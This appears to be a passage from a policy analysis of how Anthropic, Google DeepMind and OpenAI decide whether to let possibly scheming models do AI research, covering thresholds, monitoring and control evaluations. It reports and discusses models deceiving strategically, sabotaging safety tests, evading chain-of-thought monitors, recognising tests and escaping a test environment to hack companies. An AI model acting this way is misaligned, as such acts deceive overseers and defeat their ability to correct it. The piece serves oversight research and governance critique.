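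The policy also does not define "large-scale" or "fully autonomous", so a model that ran experiments for a week and then waited for a person to approve its summary might fall outside the minimum. Anthropic would still have to cover such a model if it judged the added risk significant.

Suppose Anthropic finds that an internal research model has been weakening safety tests and hiding the changes. If it concludes that this makes the model significantly riskier than those it has already analysed in public, it has to publish an analysis within 30 days. In its next Risk Report, it also has to review whether its decision to deploy the model still looks reasonable. Meanwhile, the two executives could remove the model from safety research, add monitoring or leave it where it was. All three choices would comply with the policy if Anthropic reported them properly.

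Publishing a safeguard mildly constrains Anthropic. If a Risk Report describes a protection, such as human review of code, Anthropic has to maintain it or report the change, and should try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. Karnofsky saw a similar effect after Anthropic published its ASL-3 safeguards report. Staff who considered loosening a safeguard would point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. This could discourage Anthropic from gradually removing checks on research models, but only the checks it had described.

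External review could make the disclosures more reliable. An outside reviewer sees the report with almost no redactions, must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and publishes its own assessment. Anthropic has to arrange a review only when a report covers a model above the automated R&D threshold and leaves out so much that an outside researcher could not judge its conclusions. Since version 3.2, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review and has to approve the reviewers. METR reviewed Anthropic's work before either rule required it.

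The external review comes too late to serve as a check on the decision. The two executives approve the report before Anthropic sends it to reviewers. Anthropic sends it within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. Anthropic says it wants to complete external reviews before the board and trust see a report, and may require this later.

### The remaining promises to delay

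An appendix to the policy contains Anthropic's commitments about competitors. Its two promises to delay apply only to a "highly capable" model, meaning one above the automated R&D threshold.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
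| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Delay until its own protections match or exceed theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | Nothing specific |

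The appendix does not include the situation in the last row, which Zvi identified as a gap and considers the most likely. One careless competitor is also enough to release Anthropic from the second promise.

Both promises to delay require good evidence about other companies, so neither clearly applies if Anthropic is unsure how close its competitors are. That uncertainty leaves Anthropic free to continue, whereas under the old policy, uncertainty about a model called for stronger safeguards.

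Evidence of scheming cannot trigger either promise by itself. If Anthropic caught a model below the automated R&D threshold sabotaging its successor's safety tests, neither promise would apply. If the model were above the threshold and Anthropic had a clear lead, such evidence could matter a great deal, because it would then be very hard to write a strong argument for safety.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) added that Anthropic remains free to pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. This clause adds no condition that would require a pause. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer.

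### How the automated R&D threshold changed

Anthropic has defined this threshold in three ways since February 2026. In version 3.0 of the policy, a model reached it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year. Anthropic later explained that this meant doubling the speed at which AI capabilities improve, not doubling researchers' productivity, as some readers had thought.

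Version 3.1, from April, set two conditions, either of which would meet the threshold. The first was that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers for no more than five times the cost. The second was that Anthropic observed or expected AI progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase.

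In Anthropic's example of doubled progress, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve 3-fold in a year, which together increase effective scale 9-fold. Two such years increase it 81-fold (9 × 9). Progress has doubled if effective scale grows 81-fold in a single year, not 18-fold.

On the same figures, faster research may not reach the threshold. If automation doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, algorithms would improve 9-fold in a year instead of 3-fold. Computing power would still grow 3-fold, so the total gain would be 27-fold, or one and a half years of normal progress. To reach 81-fold without faster growth in computing power, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, three times the usual pace.

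Version 3.4 made the threshold harder to reach. Progress must now be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without AI's help and the fastest sustained rate it has observed without that help, measured over at least three generations of models. The trend must also seem likely to lead to further acceleration, whereas version 3.1 required only that this be possible.

Suppose annual gains would have fallen from 9-fold to 3-fold without AI tools, but stay at 9-fold with them. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, so it would meet the numerical condition in version 3.1 but not the one in version 3.4, which still requires an 81-fold gain. Anthropic explained in the July changelog that if AI is only offsetting a slowdown from other causes, the most likely outcome may be that progress continues at the same rate. The threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic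 self-improvement, which Anthropic admits has been hard to define.

That is a reasonable choice for detecting a sudden acceleration, but a poor one for limiting the damage a scheming model could do. In the example, the company depends on AI for half of its progress, so a model that sabotaged this research could do serious harm even if the overall rate of progress had not changed. The misalignment threshold might still cover the model, but the only response planned under that threshold is disclosure.

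A measure of delegation would track this risk more closely, and Anthropic now publishes one. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released the same month, nevertheless finds no sustained doubling of progress.

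These two findings are compatible. If Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, tasks that had to be done one after another would take 74 per cent of the original time. The work would then be about 35 per cent faster, well short of double the speed. Claude also helps with work it does not lead, so the real effect could be larger. However, faster research does not make computing power grow faster.

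Anthropic could use the index to set an earlier trigger. For example, it might require an independent review before Claude leads more than half of the company's safety research. The policy suggests that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds may be sensible, and Zvi asked for a threshold between the abilities of Opus 4.6 and the automated R&D threshold. Someone other than Claude would need to do the rating, because a scheming model could understate how much of the work it led.

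Anthropic may now have crossed the automated R&D threshold. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a short AI-written article from 19 November that cites the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic has announced the activation of part of its policy. It also reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, has criticised Anthropic's part in a race towards AI that can build itself. This criticism makes it plausible that the activated part concerns the automated R&D threshold, but the evidence is thin. If Anthropic has crossed the threshold, its promises to delay could now apply, depending on its competitors, and a heavily redacted Risk Report would require external review.

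### How Anthropic rated misalignment risk in 2026

Anthropic's first Risk Report, published with version 3.0, rated the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". It used the same four claims as the sabotage risk report from earlier that month. Zvi accepted the conclusion for Opus 4.6, mainly because the model was not capable enough to hide a dangerous goal or carry out a complex plan. He compared this to finding that a bomb with an unknown timer will not go off immediately. The same argument becomes weaker with each more capable model, because a model that behaves well while it would be caught may behave differently once it can get away with sabotage.

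He also questioned the report's focus on models with a consistent hostile goal. A model might do safety research badly because the task did not engage it, or because it preferred a different result from the one its users wanted. It might never think of this as sabotage. A monitor that searched its reasoning for a plan to deceive would find nothing, even though the research was just as bad.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August, in which the company raised its rating to "low" after the disclosures about its cybersecurity evaluations, makes a more elaborate argument. It has eight claims instead of four and deals separately with misalignment that Anthropic already knows about, misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and hidden misalignment that affects everything a model does. For the last of these, which is closest to scheming in Carlsmith's sense, the report makes two main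 claims:

- Severe misalignment of this kind is very unlikely.
- If it does exist, Anthropic's safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

The low rating therefore still depends heavily on the claim that such misalignment is absent. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an examination of how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. None of these is conclusive alone, and some could fail together. If a model can hide its goals from an alignment assessment, an earlier model may have done so too, and Anthropic's good experience with it would be misleading. The report acknowledges that it could be wrong if, for example, models' covert abilities are stronger or their evaluation awareness is more widespread than Anthropic believes.

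How Anthropic interprets an incident also affects the rating. Calvin criticised a letter to Congress in which Anthropic attributed its models' intrusions into outside systems mainly to misconfigured tests rather than misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from that position. Both explanations could be partly true, since a misconfigured test can give a model an opportunity to intrude that it should still not take. A policy that tied action to incidents would need a rule, set in advance, for treating such cases. Anthropic's policy leaves this to the people who write and approve the Risk Report.

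The new rating did not restrict delegation, because the policy attaches no action to a move from "very low" to "low". If Anthropic judges the risk from the industry's models to be high and relies heavily on the argument that its own models add little to it, the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report in addition to the two executives. This is the closest the policy comes to an escalation rule, and a "low" rating is far from triggering it.

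The rating may well be correct. According to Zvi, METR questioned the Risk Report's methodology but agreed that the risk was low. The change also suggests that, as Karnofsky hoped, Anthropic can now publish a less favourable judgement more easily than it could when some judgements might have required a pause. Anthropic's assessments can inform its executives, its staff and outsiders, but the policy doesn't specify what rating would make the company take research away from Claude.

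## Google DeepMind's deceptive alignment provisions

Since April 2026, Google's safety framework has required the company to judge the risk acceptable before it automates machine learning research with a model that is good enough at evading oversight. Evidence about whether the model schemes can affect this judgement. Google's own staff decide, and the company sets no figure for acceptable risk.

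Google's framework covers the Gemini models built by Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page lists four versions of the framework. The first, from May 2024, had a threshold for autonomous models. Google dropped that threshold in February 2025 and covered most of the same risk in a new section on deceptive alignment, which it has since rewritten twice.

### Version 2.0 planned for a hostile model

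Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) defines deceptive alignment as the risk that AI systems "purposefully undermine human control". Google took no position on how likely this was. The definition is narrower than scheming, because a model that hides a failed experiment is not necessarily trying to escape human control.

Google set two Critical Capability Levels for this risk. A Critical Capability Level is a level of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. Both levels concern instrumental reasoning, or reasoning about the means to a goal. Google looked in particular for situational awareness, the ability to work out and use relevant facts about the setting in which the model runs, and stealth, the ability to get around basic oversight.

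At Instrumental Reasoning Level 1, a model has enough of both abilities that, without safeguards, Google cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. Google's safeguard for this level was an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought in high-stakes deployments. At Level 2, Google cannot rule out the same danger even with monitoring. Google offered no safeguard for Level 2 and wrote only that it was researching the problem.

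Google also described two arguments a developer could make that a model is safe to use. One is that the model is below Level 1 and so can't do substantial damage. The other is that monitoring would catch the model if it tried. The developer has to confirm this with a "control evaluation", in which testers try to defeat the safeguards as a hostile model would. If neither argument works, the model has reached Level 2.

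Google wanted these arguments to hold even if the model were trying to undermine human control, so an honest model and a schemer would face the same restrictions. This is an advantage because a schemer can fake good motives in a test more easily than it can defeat a monitor that a skilled team has failed to defeat. Under this approach, what Google let a model do would have depended heavily on studies of whether it could evade monitoring, and not at all on studies of how often it schemed.

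But Google committed itself to very little. It called the section exploratory, wrote that monitoring "may be applied", and warned that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted something similar. It promised to review a safety case only for misuse risks and only before general public release, so the promise did not cover a model used solely inside Google. Its strongest statement was a general one, that it might put deployment or further development on hold if available safeguards were not sufficient.

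### Version 3.0 added internal research and weakened the misalignment levels

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) kept both instrumental reasoning levels almost word for word but called them "illustrative only". It referred to misalignment instead of deceptive alignment, and to agents that could become difficult to control, intentionally or not. Seven months earlier, Google had believed monitoring to be an effective safeguard at Level 1, but Version 3.0 called it "one possible mitigation". The new version also removed the two arguments for safe use and the sentence about putting deployment or development on hold.

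Google also set no risk acceptance criteria for these levels, meaning it did not state when it could use a model that had reached one. Under this part of the framework, finding that a model had reached Level 2 would not have obliged Google to do anything.

In the same document, Google tightened its rules on machine learning research. Version 2.0 had treated research ability as a misuse risk, in which somebody uses a powerful model to build other dangerous models. In version 3.0, Google gave research ability a separate domain and promised to review a safety case before any "large scale internal deployment" of a model that had reached one of its research levels. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that models this capable might act without direction and that developers would probably build them into the process of making and deploying AI.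 The framework now covered research delegation, but a model's research ability triggered the review, not its ability to deceive.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) brought the two subjects together in one domain and replaced the illustrative levels with a working rule.

| Clause | Version 2.0 (February 2025) | Version 3.0 (September 2025) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
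| Name of the risk | Deceptive alignment | Misalignment | Machine learning research and misalignment, jointly |
| Lower level | Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 | The same | Stealth and Situational Awareness Tracked Capability Level |
| Response at the lower level | Monitor reasoning in high-stakes deployments | Possibly monitor reasoning in high-stakes internal deployments | Assess the remaining risk, and add safeguards if it is unacceptable |
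| Upper level | Instrumental Reasoning Level 2, with a promise of research | The same | None for stealth; two levels for research ability |
| When Google may use a model at the lower level | Safety case expected in future | No criteria | Safeguards are sufficient, or harmful propensities are very unlikely |
| Internal research use | No specific rule | Safety case for large-scale use at the research levels | Risk decision for high-risk use from the tracked level upwards |
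| Who decides | Three councils named as examples | "Appropriate governance function" | The same |

### How the version 3.1 rule works

A Tracked Capability Level marks abilities that could lead to significant harm but not severe harm. Google introduced the category, Flynn and colleagues wrote in an April update to their post, to spot and evaluate less extreme risks sooner. The definition of the Stealth and Situational Awareness level is nearly identical to that of the old Instrumental Reasoning Level 1. The difference is that a model's reaching it now has consequences:

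1. Before it first releases a new model outside the company, Google tests the model's abilities and compares them with the levels in the framework.
2. If the model is below every level, Google treats the risk as acceptable.
3. If the model is at the tracked level, Google may use it on either of two grounds. Its safeguards may have reduced the risk of significant harm to an acceptable level. Or Google may judge the model "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that such harm would require.
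4. Google must also consider its protection of the model's weights adequate.
5. An internal body must accept the remaining risk before any external deployment or high-risk internal deployment. Google repeats the assessment periodically and adds safeguards if it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable without them.

Google defines high-risk internal deployments as uses by its own employees that could enable severe harm. Its two examples are building internal security infrastructure and automating machine learning research. The definition is based on a deployment's purpose, whereas version 3.0 used its scale. Purpose is a better test for delegated research because a small team that lets a model write and grade the safety tests for the next Gemini could do more damage than thousands of employees who use it to draft emails.

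The two grounds do not apply to further development, so Google can keep training a model that it has judged too risky to use. There is a good reason for this exemption, since more training may fix the problem, but it may also make the model better at hiding it. It is unclear how the rule applies when a model takes part in its own development, for example by grading the answers on which Google then trains it. Google could classify this as further development, which the rule exempts, or as automated machine learning research, which the rule covers.

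Timing is also a weakness. Google commits to a full capability assessment before a model's first *external* deployment, but its researchers may use the model for months before then. Google says it manages risk throughout development and checks various versions of a model as it finishes training them, but the restriction on internal use takes effect only once someone has established that the model is at the tracked level. That may not have happened by the time an engineer wants to use an unreleased model for safety research.

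### How scheming evidence could decide delegation

A research team at Google might want a model at the tracked level to write and grade safety tests. If a good study finds no sign of scheming, Google can use it to argue that the model is very unlikely to have harmful propensities, and approve the work on that ground alone. If the study finds that the model secretly alters some of the tests, Google can hardly make that argument and must instead show that its safeguards are sufficient. If it can't, the framework doesn't allow the deployment.

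When Google assesses whether safeguards are strong enough, it also considers the model's propensity for misalignment and the number and severity of past incidents, among other factors. The worse the findings about scheming, the stronger the safeguards must be before a deployment is appropriate.

The same study could therefore lead to unrestricted delegation, delegation under closer monitoring, or no delegation, which makes it useful to a decision-maker. OpenAI's 2025 framework would have required nothing of a model like o3, however often it acted covertly, and the misalignment threshold in Anthropic's current policy leads to disclosure. Of the three, only Google's text formally allows a finding about scheming to keep an existing model from research work without the company first having to show that the model could replace its researchers or pass a comparable research threshold.

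The second ground has a serious flaw. It applies only when a model has the stealth and situational awareness to get around basic oversight, and a model needs the same abilities to recognise a test of its motives and behave well in it. Google can therefore rely on good behaviour just when it becomes easier to fake. Version 2.0 avoided this problem by assuming that the model was hostile.

Because version 2.0 assumed hostility, a developer following it could not have used a model that could defeat every available monitor, even if that model was perfectly honest. Google may reasonably want to take account of evidence that a model does not have harmful goals. But ordinary behavioural tests are not enough for a model this capable. Google would need evidence that a scheming model could not easily fake, such as signs from inside the model or results from a test that has caught models deliberately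 trained to scheme and conceal it.

### What the rule leaves to judgement

Google has not put a number on "very unlikely", "acceptable" or "significant", so two officials could apply the rule correctly and reach different conclusions. In the earlier worked example, a clean test result left a 2.4 per cent chance that the model was a schemer. One official could call that very unlikely, while another could object that about one in every 42 such models would be a schemer helping to build its successor.

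The trigger is also imprecise. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the definition of the tracked level "notably vague" and says it is unclear which evaluations Google would use to decide whether a model has reached it. The newsletter also complains that Google does not explain the difference between significant and severe harm for biological and chemical weapons. The same distinction separates the tracked level from the research levels above it, and it is no easier to apply there.

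Google adds a principle of proportionality, which weighs a safeguard and its effects against the expected impact of the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". Some such weighing is unavoidable, but Google does it case by case, when the model may already be doing useful work. This exposes the decision to the commercial pressure that a trigger fixed in advance is supposed to guard against.

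Google leaves the decision to what it calls the appropriate governance function. Version 2.0 gave examples of the bodies that approve its response plans, including Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council. The current text describes legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures but does not name a body, so an outsider cannot tell whether the people who decide also depend on the model's work. Google reviews the framework at least once a year, and corporate governance bodies review any new version. Google does not promise a notice period for changes or protection for a decision already under way.

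Outsiders may also never learn that Google has made such a decision. Google aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. It states no such aim for the tracked level, where most decisions about scheming would arise.

### The two machine learning research levels

Above the tracked level, Google has two critical levels for research ability:

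| Level | What the model has done or can do | Security Google recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration level 1 | Its use has made AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate | Level 3 on RAND's scale for protecting model weights |
| Automation level 1 | It can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost | Level 4, if the whole industry adopts it |

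At either research level, Google has to write a safety case before any external or high-risk internal deployment, showing that safeguards have reduced the risk of severe harm to an acceptable level. Evidence about the model's propensities can support the case but is not enough on its own, although it can be sufficient at the tracked level. The stricter requirement is appropriate because more capable models are more dangerous and harder to test.

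The acceleration level has become harder to trigger. In version 2.0, it covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development, and the example was a doubling of the 2020 to 2024 rate. Google deleted "can" and the example in version 3.0, and version 3.1 has the same wording. A model now reaches the level only after its use has made progress substantially faster. By then it would presumably have done a lot of research, so the safety case that is supposed to come before high-risk internal deployment would come during it.

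To try to prevent this, Google sets alert thresholds slightly before critical levels, so that it has time to assess the model and plan a response. Google also monitors how much its own research has sped up, because it reasonably assumes that no outsider will try harder than Google to speed up research with its models. The amount of warning depends on where Google sets the alert threshold, and it has no alert thresholds for the tracked level.

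Like Anthropic's automated R&D threshold, the acceleration level can miss a model that is well placed to sabotage research but does not speed it up. Under version 3.1, a model that graded every safety test at Google would reach the tracked level if it was stealthy enough, but it might not reach any research level. Google has dropped Instrumental Reasoning Level 2, so it also has no separate threshold for a model that can defeat monitoring. Such a model would stay at the tracked level, which requires no safety case, until its research ability qualified it for a higher level.

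### How Google tests for stealth and situational awareness

The tests behind the tracked level come from a 2025 paper by Mary Phuong and colleagues. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the paper's argument and methods. Phuong and colleagues considered how a misaligned model might cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions. They argued that a model would need basic situational awareness and the stealth of a top human expert to do any of these.

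If that is right, a developer can show that a model is safe in this respect by showing that it lacks either ability, without establishing anything about the model's motives. This is the "cannot scheme" argument that Balesni and colleagues described in 2024, with tests added.

In the stealth tests, the model must achieve a devious objective without arousing suspicion. In one, Strategic Rule Breaking, the model acts as a customer support agent that has to resolve as many tickets as possible while following rules for handling them. It can work faster by breaking the rules, but a separate system makes occasional checks and penalises violations. The model gets the best score if it works out how the checks operate and breaks the rules when it is unlikely to be caught. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the other tests are Cover Your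 Tracks, Decision Sabotage, Oversight Pattern and Classifier Evasion.

The situational awareness tests measure whether a model can reason about itself as a program running in a particular place. In Max Tokens, the model's settings allow it to write only a very short text at a time, but the task requires a long one. To succeed, the model has to notice the limit, find its own configuration file and change it.

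These tests measure capability rather than propensity, as the Future of Life Institute noted when it classified them. A low score is therefore reassuring only if the model was trying to do well. This is less of a problem here than in most capability tests, because a model would need situational awareness and stealth to recognise the test and underperform without being noticed. A model far below the level would probably do this badly. Low scores become less reassuring as models approach the level, when Google most needs to rely on them.

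A model that can sometimes solve a task may also fail every attempt by chance. Google gave most models 50 attempts at each task. A model with a 2 per cent chance of solving a pass-or-fail task on each attempt would fail all 50 about 36 per cent of the time. Whether such a model is dangerous depends on whether it can choose when to act and on what happens when it fails.

### Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro

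Google tested Gemini 3 Pro under version 3.0 and reported in November 2025 that the model had reached none of the critical levels. Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges, though Google counts five stealth tests in one passage. The scores were broadly similar to those of the Gemini 2.5 models, and in many cases lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Gemini 3 Pro did notably better on two situational awareness tests and much worse on Oversight Pattern. Google ran the tests on a slightly earlier version of the model and expected the final one to perform about the same.

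The alert thresholds Google reports for Gemini 2.5 in this document are for misuse. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the threshold for cyberattacks, and Deep Think also reached the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Gemini 3 Pro fell short of Instrumental Reasoning Level 1, and the Gemini 2.5 models scored about as well as it did on stealth and situational awareness, so they were probably below that level too.

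Google tested research ability with five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems that each take a human engineer several hours. It left out the other two because they need internet access. Gemini 3 Pro had 16 two-hour attempts at each task, and Google counted the best attempt on most tasks. The model scored about twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on two tasks and about the same on the rest. Its overall score was still well below the alert threshold. Google argued that a model that does poorly on such a narrow range of research tasks is unlikely to speed up AI progress as a whole. That seems sound, but it provides little evidence about whether a model could spoil the research it does.

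Among the threats Google lists under machine learning research is growing dependence on untrusted systems, in which a highly capable assistant "could subtly subvert development". Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro was better able to sabotage AI research than earlier Gemini models, but did not consistently succeed at complex sabotage with many steps. They thought it unlikely to be capable of causing a catastrophe on its own by sabotaging research inside Google, and Google's experts agreed.

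Before the model's release, independent testers also examined its propensity for scheming, including in scenarios that imitated unmonitored AI research inside a company. They found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's experts reviewed the finding and accepted that users might encounter such deception in rare real situations. But they concluded that severe harm was very unlikely, because the model was not good enough at stealth or situational awareness.

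That conclusion is reasonable for a model that solved one stealth challenge out of four. The finding could not have changed the formal decision. Under version 3.0, the misalignment levels had no acceptance criteria, so no rule would have applied even to a model that reached them. Under version 3.1, Gemini 3 Pro would have been below the tracked level, and Google would have deemed the risk acceptable without considering the model's propensities. If the same model had been stealthier, the finding would have mattered a lot, because Google could hardly have called the model very unlikely to have harmful propensities.

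Google also examined whether people could follow the model's reasoning, which monitoring depends on. By automated measures, 99.98 per cent of records of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning were comprehensible and 99.85 per cent were informative about its output, no worse than for Gemini 2.5. These figures describe how the model reasons by default and do not measure whether it could write innocent-looking reasoning to conceal something.

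*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a later post on the Alignment Forum, provides more systematic evidence about propensity. It describes Gram, a tool that tests models for sabotage in simulated work settings. Gemini models misbehaved in about 2 to 3 per cent of the scenarios, and in up to 8 per cent when an automated auditor was probing for failures. Gemini 3 models produced notably more reasoning related to scheming than Gemini 2.5 models did. Gemini models usually behaved better when they recognised a test, but sometimes behaved worse.

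This is the kind of evidence that the second ground in version 3.1 requires, and it shows how hard that ground is to apply. Under a literal reading, a model that sabotages 2 per cent of test scenarios has the propensity. But some of those scenarios may have been unrealistic, and some of the sabotage may have been too minor to cause significant harm. Google would have to decide which failures count, and its framework contains no method for doing so.

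### Gemini 4 Argon

Google published the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), on its most advanced model, in October. Google's companion post on the model's safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), came out on 13 October. At 217 pages, the report is far more detailed than the one on Gemini 3 Pro. It includes an assessment against the tracked level, a broader assessment of the risk of losing control, and an assessment of Argon's alignment.

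According to the summary quoted in Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" the tracked level for Stealth and Situational Awareness and the critical levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons information. The version 3.1 rule applies only to a model that has reached the tracked level, and this wording leaves open whether Argon has. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google said that if it could not rule out that a model had reached a critical level, it would disclose this and apply safeguards accordingly. It seems to have done much the same for Argon.

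Google's main response was to build a platform that monitors both the reasoning and the actions of its AI agents and alerts a dedicated response team. According to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google's most ambitious AI model yet*, Google said at launch that this would let it stop the model when needed. Google also avoids training Argon directly against the monitors, because that could teach the model to hide its reasoning instead of improving its behaviour. These measures fit the first ground in the rule, that safeguards have made the risk acceptable.

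It is less clear how good the safeguards are. Google calls monitoring of the chain of thought one of its most effective techniques. Zvi reports that Argon's reasoning is readable by default, but that the model can often defeat such monitoring when it has a motive to, though it then performs worse on hard tasks. This drop in performance gives some protection for difficult research, but less where sabotage is easy, such as leaving a safety test slightly too lenient. In those cases, Google has to rely on monitoring the model's actions. Under version 2.0, a finding like this would have directly raised the question of whether Argon had reached Instrumental Reasoning Level 2.

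The evidence on Argon's motives is also hard to interpret. Zvi writes that the model recognises tests much more often than its predecessors did, and that the evidence is mixed on how much this affects the results. He quotes a passage in which Argon decides against a "compiler hijack" because it would become a famous example of deceptive AI in a research paper. Good behaviour for that reason gives Google little basis for predicting what the model would do if it thought nobody would find out.

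Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but it did find that AI is automating some components of the research, with people still involved. If so, some delegation of the kind that version 3.1 calls high-risk may already be under way, well below the level at which Google would have to write a safety case.

Zvi thinks Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have so far made practical decisions that seemed reasonable, but that none of them is willing to commit to anything. He notes that all three increasingly run many tests and then judge the results as a whole, which works in a company with a strong safety culture but fails completely in one that only wants to appear safe. He also found many of the scores in the Argon report impossible to interpret, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell which kind of company produced them.

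Google also considers past incidents in its assessment. In September 2026, according to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Gemini models had escaped a test environment and hacked three companies. This incident should have raised the standard that Argon's safeguards had to meet, but Google's framework does not specify by how much.

Google limited Argon's first release to members of a programme for governments and trusted partners. This restricted use outside the company, but Google was already using the model internally for quantum computing research, moving large codebases between systems, and managing memory across its data centres.

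## OpenAI's self-improvement thresholds and misalignment safeguards

OpenAI's framework has two thresholds for models that speed up AI research. OpenAI must protect the model from theft at the lower threshold and stop development at the higher one. The framework's only firm requirement to guard against a misaligned model working inside the company depends on a different ability, hacking. When a model first seemed to trigger that requirement, in February 2026, OpenAI said it had never meant the requirement to apply to such a model.

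### What the two levels require

In the 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defines AI self-improvement as a system's ability to accelerate AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI has to do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Have the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Meet its High standard for security controls |
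| Critical | Fully automate AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

A High model must generally have sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, while a Critical model must have them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Deployment can include internal use, because the framework covers agents that only OpenAI's staff use if those agents are a substantial advance in capability. An unreleased research agent could therefore fall under the rules for High models, but the only specific requirement for self-improvement at that level is security.

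OpenAI treats High as a milestone on the way to Critical, by which it should have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security that a Critical model would need. At Critical, it fears that new risks, including risks to human control of the system, could emerge faster than its oversight can identify them. That makes Critical more dangerous, but it doesn't explain why High requires so few safeguards. An assistant that works with every researcher could weaken a safety test long before research speeds up fivefold.

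Some of the security controls would hinder a saboteur. For example, changes to critical infrastructure should need approval from several people. But the controls mainly restrict who can reach a system, and a model could sabotage a safety test without breaking any access rule if an engineer had asked it to rewrite the test.

The speed test for Critical would give a late warning, and OpenAI calls it a lagging indicator. OpenAI's example is a model that makes it possible to complete, in four weeks, an advance as large as the one from o1 to o3, which implies that such an advance would take about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would have gone through about three generations, or more than a year of progress at the old pace, before a model met this test. The superhuman research agent is supposed to be the leading indicator, but the framework does not specify how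 to recognise it.

### Research categories have no binding trigger

OpenAI put the abilities closest to scheming in a separate list of research categories, which it thought it could not yet measure or model well enough to track formally. The list includes sandbagging and undermining safeguards, the responses to which came up in connection with o3. Undermining safeguards covers deceiving overseers, colluding with monitoring models, and planting weaknesses in safeguard code. Unlike the tracked categories, these two cover a model's propensity as well as its ability.

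Long-range autonomy, also a research category, is the ability to carry out a long series of actions sufficient to cause a High-level harm, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. The listed response is to require a report on misalignment safeguards if the model is also High or Critical in any tracked category.

That would be a useful rule for research delegation, but OpenAI lists it only as a "potential response". For these categories, OpenAI promises to study the threats, develop better tests and share summaries where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group then considers whether the findings justify changing OpenAI's practices or the framework.

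Suppose OpenAI caught a research model planting a flaw in its monitoring code. If the model were below High in all three tracked categories, even the potential response would not apply. If it were High only in biology, OpenAI would be expected to show that its existing safeguards still worked despite the sabotage. But it could do that by strengthening its defences against terrorists and keep using the model for research.

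### When OpenAI must guard against a misaligned model

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, welcomed the attention to misaligned models used inside the company, which the previous framework had covered in one sentence. But it complained that only the cybersecurity category clearly triggers safeguards against them. The specific requirements for High models support this criticism:

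| Category | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Required | Required before external deployment | Not listed |
| Cybersecurity | Required | Required for external deployment | Required for large-scale internal deployment |
| AI self-improvement | Required | Not listed | Not listed |

Other passages apply more broadly. When OpenAI selects safeguards for any deployment, it considers both malicious users and misaligned models as possible causes of harm. An appendix on misaligned models refers to "several" tracked categories. OpenAI could therefore decide that a model with High research ability needs misalignment safeguards, and the general rule about sufficient safeguards would support that decision. But the decision would rest on OpenAI's own judgement about the risks, because only the cybersecurity row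 specifies both the safeguard and the use that requires it.

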